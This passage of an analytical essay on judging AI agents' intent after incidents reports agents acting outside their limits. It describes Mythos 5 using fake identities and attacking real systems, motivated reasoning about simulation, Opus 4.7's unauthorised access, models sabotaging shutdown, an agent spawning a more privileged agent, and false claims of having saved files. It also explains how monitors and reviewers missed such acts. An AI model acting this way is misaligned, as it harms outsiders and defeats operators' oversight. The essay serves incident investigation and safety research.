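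AISI looked for bias differently in its own incident, in which Mythos 5 invented identities to press an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often pointed out that his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and inferred that he was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so its presence doesn't help distinguish a human from an AI agent.

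Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often models used them. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain it. Every invalid argument it made supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to continue. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

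The lopsidedness of the invalid arguments is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was a real person. Arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be invalid, whatever the model's motive. A better test would include cases where the target is simulated but concluding that it is real would be convenient for the model. If the model then produced bad arguments that the target was real, convenience would be the likely cause.

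### Changing one thing and running it again

In an edited rerun, investigators restart the agent from a point in the record with one piece of evidence changed, then compare its actions with those in unedited reruns. This test doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. If the agent attacked because it thought the target was fake, strong signs that the target is real should make it attack less often.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the package plan and added cues such as genuine security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%, whether the cues suggested a real system or a fake one. In one rerun, it wrote that the target looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless.

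Mythos 5 behaved differently when investigators added one line stating plainly that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. It never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. This counts against the idea that the model was indifferent to whether it attacked real people. The model seems instead to have let itself proceed while any doubt remained. In ordinary terms, that is closer to recklessness than to a wish to do harm, and it fits Anthropic's second verdict better than its first.

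AISI's results are less reassuring. Its team edited the summary of Mythos 5's earlier work to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real, then restarted the model as it was about to submit the malicious code. After about four edits, the model usually said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every rerun with all 16. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

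AISI's edits may have worked less well than Anthropic's blunt line partly because they sat in a summary of the past, while Anthropic's line appeared in the latest output. AISI also let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while Anthropic watched for five. Anthropic's experiments with reminders support this explanation. Investigators inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns passed before the model reached a harmful step.

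| Turns between the reminder and the harmful step | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, because a few turns of the model's own activity could override the instruction. If an AI agent keeps restarting a pump, telling it once that the stop button is final may therefore not be enough. A breaker that the agent can't reach would be more dependable.

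Edited reruns have weaknesses too. Investigators can't let a copy attack anyone, so another model has to simulate the replies to its commands, and these may not be convincing. The copies also start with a history of misconduct they didn't choose, which may make them more likely to continue it. And the contrast between what the copies said and what they did was weaker on some measures. When Anthropic asked the rerun copies of Mythos 5 whether they might be affecting real people or systems, 17% of those shown signs that the situation was real acknowledged that they might be, compared with 10% of those not shown such signs, a difference that could be due to chance.

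### A model that thought it had permission

Opus 4.7 wrote openly that it was dealing with a real website and real users, so Anthropic expected further proof to make no difference. Anthropic added a public record showing that the company behind the website had existed for years, and then added signs that the model had no permission.

| What investigators added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 touched the real system | Reruns with attempts to alter it, get past its login or scan it |
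|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on a mistaken belief about authorisation, and it changed course when someone corrected the mistake, as one would expect if its account of itself was broadly accurate. But in reruns without clues about authorisation, its reasoning included questions about ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time, so the mistake came more from failing to consider authorisation than from misjudging it.

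The difference affects how to fix the problem. A clear statement of which systems are in scope might well have prevented the attack by Opus 4.7, but it would have helped less with Mythos 5, which could disregard an instruction within a few turns.

In another edit, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a broken environment had made the task impossible. Every time, the model then gave up within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. The early Opus 4.6 model had tried to abandon its own run eight times, but the command it used didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness.

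Offering the agent an exit helps show what it wants, not just what it believes. An agent that takes the exit was probably pursuing its assigned task. One that stayed to keep attacking, with nothing left to gain from the task, would be much more likely to have an aim that nobody gave it.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also used two tools to compare Mythos 5's words with its internal activity. A natural language autoencoder turns a pattern of that activity into a paragraph of ordinary text. A template lens measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word, such as "perhaps".

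Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text suggested that something was real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby. For example, when the model described a payment page as simulated, the autoencoder's text described it as real. The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

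Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own, which seems right. They would be alarming if the tools were reliable, because they would suggest that the model doubted what it was writing. But the autoencoder can make things up, and the difference between 8.2% and 11.6% is slight. For 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the autoencoder also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer that argues the environment is simulated does justify continuing, so the phrase may describe the answer itself rather than a hidden motive.

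### What investigators did not find

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. To look for further cases, it scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

This finding is reassuring about how common such incidents are, but less so about concealment. An AI reviewer can miss misconduct that an agent explains away in its written reasoning, as Anthropic's own monitor did, and successful concealment would be the hardest thing to find. The finding also doesn't cover AISI's incident, where Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm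 in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's use of fake identities there as dishonest. An agent that can deceive a stranger to complete a task presumably also has the skill to hide its actions from the people in charge, though the two aren't the same.

To check whether its incident was a one-off, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tried eight models on them. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and most of the others in less than 10%. When Claude Opus 5 held back, it mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while Mythos 5 mainly wrote about practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. The second kind of restraint should reassure a responder much less, because it would end once the obstacle was removed.

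The newest Anthropic models hardly ever attacked, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra did attack, but in 89% of runs it wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. It was right, so its attacks may not show what it would do to real people. This uncertainty affects every test in which investigators simulate the world around a copy of an agent, and it will get worse as models become better at noticing the simulation.

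### The 2025 dispute over shutdown

A year earlier, researchers had argued about how to interpret this kind of test. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, even when Palisade had asked them to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

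In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind point out that Palisade had given the models conflicting orders, to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. The reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in Gemini, o3 and another OpenAI model.

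Palisade's researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish replied with more experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to interfere. In some versions of the test, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. The results depended heavily on the prompt. Models resisted more when the text implied that they would never run again and, surprisingly, when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions rather than the user's message.

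Rajamanoharan and Nanda showed that ambiguous instructions were enough to explain the original result in the models they tested, so those models were following instructions more than defying them. Palisade showed that some models still resist shutdown when the instructions are clear. But such a model may still be fixated on its task, and Palisade's variations don't establish a wish to survive. The exit test would help here too, because a model whose only goal is to finish the maths should not resist shutdown once it has done so.

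For a safety engineer, the motive may matter less than Palisade's critics suggest. Somebody will eventually write the instructions badly, and an operator needs the stop button to work when that happens.

### Lessons from ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI gave a broader warning by comparing research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers don't share) with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and collected striking anecdotes, such as apes that seemed to invent new words. Then Herbert Terrace reviewed film of his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made.

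Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in research on AI scheming. They objected that researchers relied on anecdotes, often had no control condition, lacked a clear theory of scheming, and described results in language that implied beliefs and desires. They wanted the research to continue with better methods, and they didn't argue that scheming was impossible.

Researchers who look for scheming can fairly answer that an anecdote is sometimes enough. One clear case shows that a model will sometimes blackmail someone, whereas one good sentence could not show that apes have language. As Dennett argued, words like "want" can also be useful without implying an inner life, provided they help predict what the system does next. By 2026, agents had also broken into real companies without any researcher trying to provoke them, although the agents were doing hacking exercises with their usual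 safeguards turned off.

The objection about controls has held up best. Anthropic based its July verdict on striking passages of reasoning from a few runs, and a comparison of edited and unedited reruns overturned it. AISI's later investigation included controls, several models and published counts, which is much of what the investigators' colleagues had asked for. It still uses the phrase "motivated reasoning", which comes from human psychology. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive is probably to complete the task, but say this is difficult to analyse. A more cautious description would be that the model's arguments tend to favour whatever lets it continue, which is enough reason for a responder to distrust them.

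### Which tests fit within hours

A responder can stop an agent without running any of these tests. The tests help with later decisions, such as whether to trust what the agent reported and whether to give it the task again. Some are quick if the team has kept the record and can still run the same version of the model.

| Test | Likely time | What it needs beyond the saved record |
|---|---|---|
| Read the commands, then the written reasoning | Hours | Nothing |
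| Ask follow-up questions in several wordings | Hours | The same model, disconnected from its tools |
| Show key pieces of evidence to fresh copies | Hours | The same model |
| Rerun with one blunt correction, a scope reminder or an exit | Hours to days | The same model and simulated replies to its commands |
| Run many edits across several models | Weeks | Automated graders and people to check them |
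| Read internal activity | Weeks | Access to the model's internals, which usually only the developer has |
| Train a second version of the model | Weeks or months | The developer's training system |

The two investigations give a rough idea of how long this work takes. Anthropic reached its first verdict in a week and its second in nearly seven weeks. AISI published its investigation about twelve weeks after its incident. Both organizations used AI models to grade much of the output. Anthropic's staff couldn't check all the grades by hand, so the company trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

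The last test in the table has no human equivalent. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained a copy with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic had left some early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now thinks this was a mistake. It still hasn't found a single root cause.

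Outsiders without access to the model can do much less. Hugging Face had only a log of what its attackers did, so it could do little more than read it. Investigators who do have the model must make sure that the copies they test can't affect the real world. AISI never carried out the commands its copies issued, because rerunning an attack with working tools would repeat the attack.

Nearly all of the evidence on the four Anthropic incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models, though it has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check its interpretation. It has also given METR access to its staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR had less access at OpenAI, which chose the dates the records covered. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks from September and can be extended. METR was still working on its review when AISI published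 its findings in late October, and AISI was giving METR AISI's own records for a separate review.

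## Putting a probability on intent and revising it

By now the operator at the water plant may have a feeling that the pump is defying her, a note of its settings, a login record and perhaps an AI agent's written reasoning. None of these alone is enough to establish the cause. She can combine them using Bayes' rule, which gives how much each piece of evidence should change the probability of intent.

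### Base rates and likelihood ratios

She starts from a base rate, which is how often each explanation proves true among comparable alarms. If an intruder causes 2 in every 100 unexplained restarts at plants like hers, she should put the chance of an intruder at about 2% before she looks at anything else, however deliberate the pump's behavior seems.

Next she needs a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose she finds that someone logged in over the remote-maintenance link in the past hour. If such a login accompanies 80% of intrusions and 8% of other restarts, its likelihood ratio is 10.

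Bayes' rule is simplest when she writes probabilities as odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives 20 to 98, or about 17%. The login is good evidence, but an intruder is still unlikely, because innocent restarts are much more common and some of them come with a login too. It's easy to confuse the chance that an intruder would log in with the chance that a login came from an intruder.

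Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the probability of intent, and a lot of alarming evidence has a ratio close to 1. Nobody has measured the real figures, but suppose responders feel that a machine is acting on purpose in 80% of deliberate cases and 60% of other cases. The ratio is then 1.33, so the feeling should raise a 2% estimate to just under 3%.

### The pump with all four explanations

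All the figures in this example are invented. The operator's starting estimates, from past alarms, are 60% for a fault, 34% for instructed behaviour, 2% for a human attack and 4% for unsanctioned pursuit by the plant's AI agent. She then learns three things:

- She measures the tank by hand, and the level matches the sensor.
- The controller's log shows that the start commands came over the network.
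- She closes the connection they used, and within ten minutes new commands arrive by another.

She estimates how probable each finding would be under each explanation. Most faults that cause such restarts are bad sensors, so a healthy sensor would be unusual if the cause were a fault. An agent with a task to finish would probably look for another connection, and an intruder might too if he were watching.

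| | Fault | Instructed behaviour | Human attack | Unsanctioned pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting estimate** | 60% | 34% | 2% | 4% |
| Chance that the level matches | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| **Estimate after measuring the tank** | 25% | 64% | 4% | 8% |
| Chance of network commands | 5% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| **Estimate after reading the log** | 8% | 38% | 18% | 36% |
| Chance of a new connection | 2% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
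| **Final estimate** | 1% | 7% | 19% | 74% |

To get each new estimate, she multiplies the old one by the chance of the finding, then rescales the four results to add up to 100%. (The table shows rounded figures.) After she measures the tank, for example, the products are 12, 30.6, 1.8 and 3.6, which add up to 48, so the chance of a fault is 12 divided by 48, or 25%.

When comparing any two explanations, responders can reach the same answer by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The odds of unsanctioned pursuit over instructed behaviour start at 4 to 34. The likelihood ratios are 1 for the tank, 8 for the log and 12 for the new connection, so the odds become 384 to 34, or about 11 to 1.

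This calculation assumes that the findings are independent, meaning that under any given explanation, one finding doesn't make another more or less likely. That's probably wrong here. If the cause is instructed behaviour, network commands most likely come from a scheduling program on another computer, and such programs often switch to a backup connection automatically. So once the operator has seen network commands, she should expect a switch fairly often even if no agent or intruder is involved.

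Suppose she raises the chance of seeing a new connection to 50% under both a fault and instructed behaviour, and leaves the other two chances unchanged. The final estimates become 8% for a fault, 38% for instructed behaviour, 11% for an attack and 43% for unsanctioned pursuit. Unsanctioned pursuit is still the most likely cause, but only narrowly. Most of her apparent certainty came from counting one fact, that some program was sending commands over the network, almost twice.

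### Acting on an explanation that is probably false

How sure does she need to be before she acts? Let p be the probability that an explanation is true. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is what she loses by acting when the explanation is false. Let M be the cost of a miss, which is the extra loss from not acting when it's true. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

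which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose that cutting off the agent's access costs $1,000 in lost work if it is innocent, and leaving it connected costs $49,000 if it is acting with intent. The operator should then cut its access if the probability of intent is above 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 49,000), or 2%. Her starting estimate was 4%, so she should cut it before measuring the tank, even though the agent would be innocent in 24 out of 25 such cases.

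Other actions need more evidence. Suppose that taking the agent out of service for a month costs $30,000 if it's innocent, and keeping it in service costs $30,000 if it isn't. The two costs are equal, so the threshold is 50%. She would suspend the agent at 74% but not at 43%, so here the mistake about independence would change what she does. Another check is also likely to be worth its cost when the estimate is this close to a threshold, by the value-of-information calculation used earlier.

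A responder can act on a low probability of intent, but she needs stronger evidence to make an accusation. If she thinks there is a 4% chance that an agent bypassed the stop button and tells its developer that it did, her statement is probably false.

The formula also depends on an accurate value for F, the harm done by a false alarm. If colleagues start ignoring her because she disconnects the agent every week, F should include that harm.

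### What a real missile attack would look like

To estimate a likelihood ratio, a responder has to ask what she would see if the alarm were real. American and Soviet officers had to answer that question within minutes during several false warnings of nuclear attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone in the middle of the night that 250 missiles were on their way, and then, in a second call, that there were 2,200. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reproduces Robert Gates's account, in which Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live display.

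Responders could tell the simulation from an attack by checking the radars, which it didn't reach, but not by looking at the screens, since a good simulation looks like the real thing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that tension between the two countries was low, so there was some scepticism from the beginning. It was reasonable to use a base rate this way, but the same screens would therefore have been more convincing in a crisis.

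The next serious alarm came at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, 200. A faulty chip at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning centre, was randomly inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) lists three reasons why the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the sequence of a real launch, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. All three would be very surprising in a real attack but ordinary if a machine had malfunctioned.

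*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the nuclear forces researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs the night from declassified documents. At one point a display, probably the Pentagon's, showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which the people reading it were in a good position to rule out. The false displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command both depended on messages from NORAD, so they were not independent warnings. The direct feed from the sensors did not depend on those messages, and it showed no attack.

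About two minutes after the first warning, Strategic Air Command nevertheless told its bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater call this prudent, and the threshold formula supports that judgment. Bombers have only minutes to escape an attack, and starting an engine commits nobody to war, so even a small chance of attack was enough to justify the order. Launching missiles in reply would need near-certainty, because a launch on a false alarm would start the war the system was meant to deter.

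Readying bombers carries risks, though. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, journalists later asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might respond in kind, and a US official could give no assurance that they wouldn't.

Podvig is more critical of what happened three days later. NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and the false missiles reappeared. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference. By then the chance that such a display meant an attack should have been much lower than on 3 June. Podvig thinks the procedures assumed that an attack could come at any minute, and that this assumption shaped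 both the officers' judgement and their checklists, which had no option for distrusting the system.

Hart and Goldwater worried instead about whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. If officers learn to dismiss a disorderly display, an enemy has a reason to create one. Comparing sources was a better remedy. Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to check NORAD's messages against the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

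On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computer reported one American missile and then four more. He judged the alarm false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

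Petrov compared likelihoods and reached the right conclusion, but his argument was incomplete. Five missiles would be a strange way to begin a planned war, but an accident or one officer's unauthorised launch could plausibly produce that number. The radars provided better evidence, although they could not have detected real missiles until some minutes after launch. The popular story that he alone prevented a war is doubtful because the alarm went automatically to higher command centres, and Soviet plans at the time called for waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating.

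### Where base rates for AI agents could come from

A base rate depends on which past alarms a responder counts. By Hart and Goldwater's figures, the American command posts held 3,850 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to discuss what their warning system had picked up. Only 147 of these dealt with possible threats to North America. In 1979 and 1980, four alarms led to a higher-level conference, and none of them was an attack.

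When n comparable alarms include no attacks, the true rate of attacks is probably below about 3 ÷ n, the approximate upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This rule of thumb gives a limit of 0.08% if every conference counts, or 2% if only the possible threats do. It is too rough for four cases, for which an exact calculation gives 53%. An officer facing a serious alarm would want to use the cases most like it, but there were hardly any.

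Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, say the usual statistical approach defines risk as the frequency of a bad outcome "in a well-defined set of outcomes". That works for floods, but a responder judging the intent of an AI agent that invents a new way round a stop button has no obvious set to use. Political forecasters often face the same problem.

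The most useful source would be a record of every alarm an organisation's agents set off and the cause investigators eventually found, however mundane. Organisations have to start keeping this record before they need it. NORAD's spokesmen thought equipment faults produced false warning data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tried to count incidents involving AI agents from public posts. The Centre published the study in April 2026. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They used a cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, to reduce these to 183,420.

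Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot of behaviour that was more plausibly explained by scheming, or something related to it, than by a mundane cause. Merging duplicates and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

In the one incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which hadn't told it to do anything like this.

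Nearly three-quarters of the incidents only just qualified. "Scheming-related" is also a broad term, covering agents that openly disobeyed as well as those that hid what they were doing. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The model's ratings matched their consensus slightly better than their ratings matched each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that the model applied the scale much as an expert would, but it doesn't show that the model or the experts were right about why the agents acted as they did, since the ratings were based only on the posts.

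The sample is far from random. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, that people post dramatic events, and that many companies forbid staff from sharing transcripts. They think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, though some of the posts may be exaggerated or fake. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7 times. But several popular new agents came out in those months, so the increase could reflect worse behaviour, more use or more interest in reporting incidents.

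Companies can search their own records, as Anthropic did after its models' break-ins, so the evidence doesn't depend on who chooses to post. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Four developers gave METR non-public information for the report.

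| Count | Where the cases came from | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Public posts on X | Moderate or stronger evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour | 698 |
| METR | Research that included non-public information from four developers | Deliberate action against users' intentions | 44 |
| Anthropic | Its own records, searched for signs of internet access | Cases as serious as its known incidents | None beyond the four |

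The three counts cover different products and kinds of misconduct, and Anthropic was looking for something much more serious than a score of 5. The counts therefore don't show that the public sees many more incidents than the companies do.

None of them gives a responder her base rate either. She needs to know what share of alarms like hers turned out to be unsanctioned pursuit. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but that's the share of posts that survived a second filter. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by the 481 million records it searched gives about one in 120 million, but nearly all of those records set off no alarm. Until somebody publishes the rate she needs, she should start with a figure from her own organisation's records and check whether a higher or lower one would change her decision.

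### Malfunction or intent as the default

Hanlon's razor is a popular rule against attributing to malice what stupidity adequately explains. Shaffer Shane and colleagues built a version of it into their scoring by instructing the model to "default to mundane error" when in doubt. This is sensible for a count that other people will cite as evidence of scheming, but it means the count can't show how many of the doubtful cases were deliberate.

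Responders have reason to assume a malfunction because faults and forgotten settings are common, people see intent too readily, and hunting for an imaginary intruder takes staff away from the broken part. They also have reason to assume intent, because overlooking it is sometimes catastrophic and an attacker benefits when everyone assumes a fault. Vitek Boden benefited in this way for nearly two months at Maroochy.

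Separating belief from action mostly resolves the disagreement. The operator should start from the base rate, so she'll usually think a malfunction more likely, but she may still cut off the agent if the probability of intent passes the threshold for acting. Hanlon's razor causes trouble when responders use it to choose an action or keep applying it after the evidence has changed. It applies only when a malfunction "adequately explains" what happened, and a corroded sensor doesn't adequately explain commands that arrive by a new connection.

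Two incidents from X show that the more harmful act can be weaker evidence of intent. Google's coding tool Antigravity, told to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's drive. One badly aimed command is enough to explain that. A Gemini agent that had permission only to make plans reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change files. The harm was smaller, but a simple misunderstanding is much less likely to produce that sequence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found it hard to verify that the more severe harms in their data came from strategic scheming.

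They also argue that as models get better at understanding and carrying out complicated tasks, incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour. If an agent has correctly followed a hundred instructions today and then deletes the one folder it was told to leave alone, it is harder to believe that it misunderstood than it would have been with a chatbot in 2023.

I think this is right about particular cases, but it doesn't follow that a growing share of alarms will be deliberate. Suppose a better model cuts errors from 90 per million tasks to 9, and deliberate violations from 10 to 1. Errors still make up 90% of the incidents. The deliberate share grows only if deliberate violations fall by a smaller percentage than errors. Capable agents also still make some ordinary mistakes. One agent in the study said it had saved a user's files, but they existed only in its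 working context and were lost when the software summarised that context.

### Whether structured methods help

Intelligence agencies have long trained analysts to compare explanations systematically. A common method is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. She counts only the inconsistencies and judges the hypothesis with the fewest to be the most likely.

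In the pump example, none of the three findings is inconsistent with either an intruder or the agent, so ACH would probably score the two explanations equally. Bayes' rule made the agent four times as likely because the starting estimate and the new connection both favoured it, and ACH leaves out both kinds of information.

A trial with 50 British intelligence analysts tested ACH on a similar problem. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and twelve clues. Half of them used ACH. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The ACH group's answers were slightly less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. The ACH group was much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this didn't improve their estimates.

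Dhami et al. (2019) examined the same analysts' written working and found that the ACH group skipped some steps. The evidence was mixed on whether the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgements.

Bayes' rule hasn't done much better in trials as a procedure for people to follow. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared analysis of competing hypotheses with a method that walked people through Bayes' theorem step by step, and neither improved accuracy. The arithmetic is correct, but poor inputs still produce poor estimates. The rule's main use for a responder may be to make her write those inputs down so that a colleague can object to them.

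Simple corrections to the estimates after they were made worked better. In the trial of 50 analysts, adjusting each person's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error by about a third. Averaging all the analysts' adjusted answers as well brought the total reduction to 61%. Some of that gain came from averaging away extreme answers, which also reduced the error when the answers were random numbers. But averaging also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which it didn't do for random numbers. Averaging the answers of only two or three people achieved most of the reduction in error. Two or three people in a control room can do this if they write down their estimates before discussing them.

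Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence* that intelligence agencies could judge substantially better if they changed how they try to correct for bias. Forecasting tournaments offer one model. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes how the Good Judgment Project won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, so decisively that IARPA dropped the other teams. The project trained its forecasters, pooled their forecasts while giving more weight to the best forecasters, and then moved the pooled probability closer to 0 or 100 percent.

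The victory is good evidence for the package, but it doesn't by itself show how much the training contributed. Training is still the easiest part for a response team to copy. Making forecasts more extreme is riskier. One method, squaring the odds, turns 70% into about 84%. This makes sense when several people reach 70% from different information, because together they know more than any one of them, but that reason doesn't apply to responders who have all read the same log.

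### Stating a verdict and revising it

A first verdict should separate what happened from why, give a probability for every explanation, and say what would change it. The operator's might read:

> Pump 2 restarted three times after a stop command. The later commands came over two network connections. We think the AI agent (43%) or a scheduling program (38%) sent them. An intruder (11%) or a fault (8%) is less likely. We have cut the agent's access. The scheduling program's log is the evidence most likely to change this estimate, and we will review it at 23:00.

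If the log shows that the program was switched off all evening, the probability of instructed behaviour should fall sharply. If it shows that the program sent every command, the agent is cleared of suspicion. Writing this down in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away and a change of mind routine. Anthropic's July verdict on its own models was much harder to revise gracefully, because the company had told the public what the models believed.

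The verdict can also include a fifth entry, "unexplained", with its own probability, for causes that nobody has thought of.

Some verdicts need outside investigators. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner.

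METR does this kind of work, so it has a stake in the proposal, but the reasons for it are good. A company should probably call in outsiders when an incident has harmed someone else, when its own product is the suspect, or when the agent could have altered the records. It should do so early, while the model and the logs still exist.

A team can check how accurate its probabilities were by scoring them once the true explanation is known. The Brier score takes the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for the true explanation and 0 for the others), squares the differences and adds them up. Putting 100% on the true explanation scores 0, putting 100% on a false one scores 2, and putting 25% on each of four explanations scores 0.75 whichever is true.

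| Verdict on the pump | Score if the agent did it | Score if the scheduling program did it |
|---|---|---|
| 74% agent, 7% instructed behaviour, 19% attack, 1% fault | 0.11 | 1.45 |
| 43% agent, 38% instructed behaviour, 11% attack, 8% fault | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The confident verdict scores better if it's right and far worse if it's wrong. The team can't tell from one case which style of judgement is better, so it should score dozens of cases, using the verdicts as people first wrote them.

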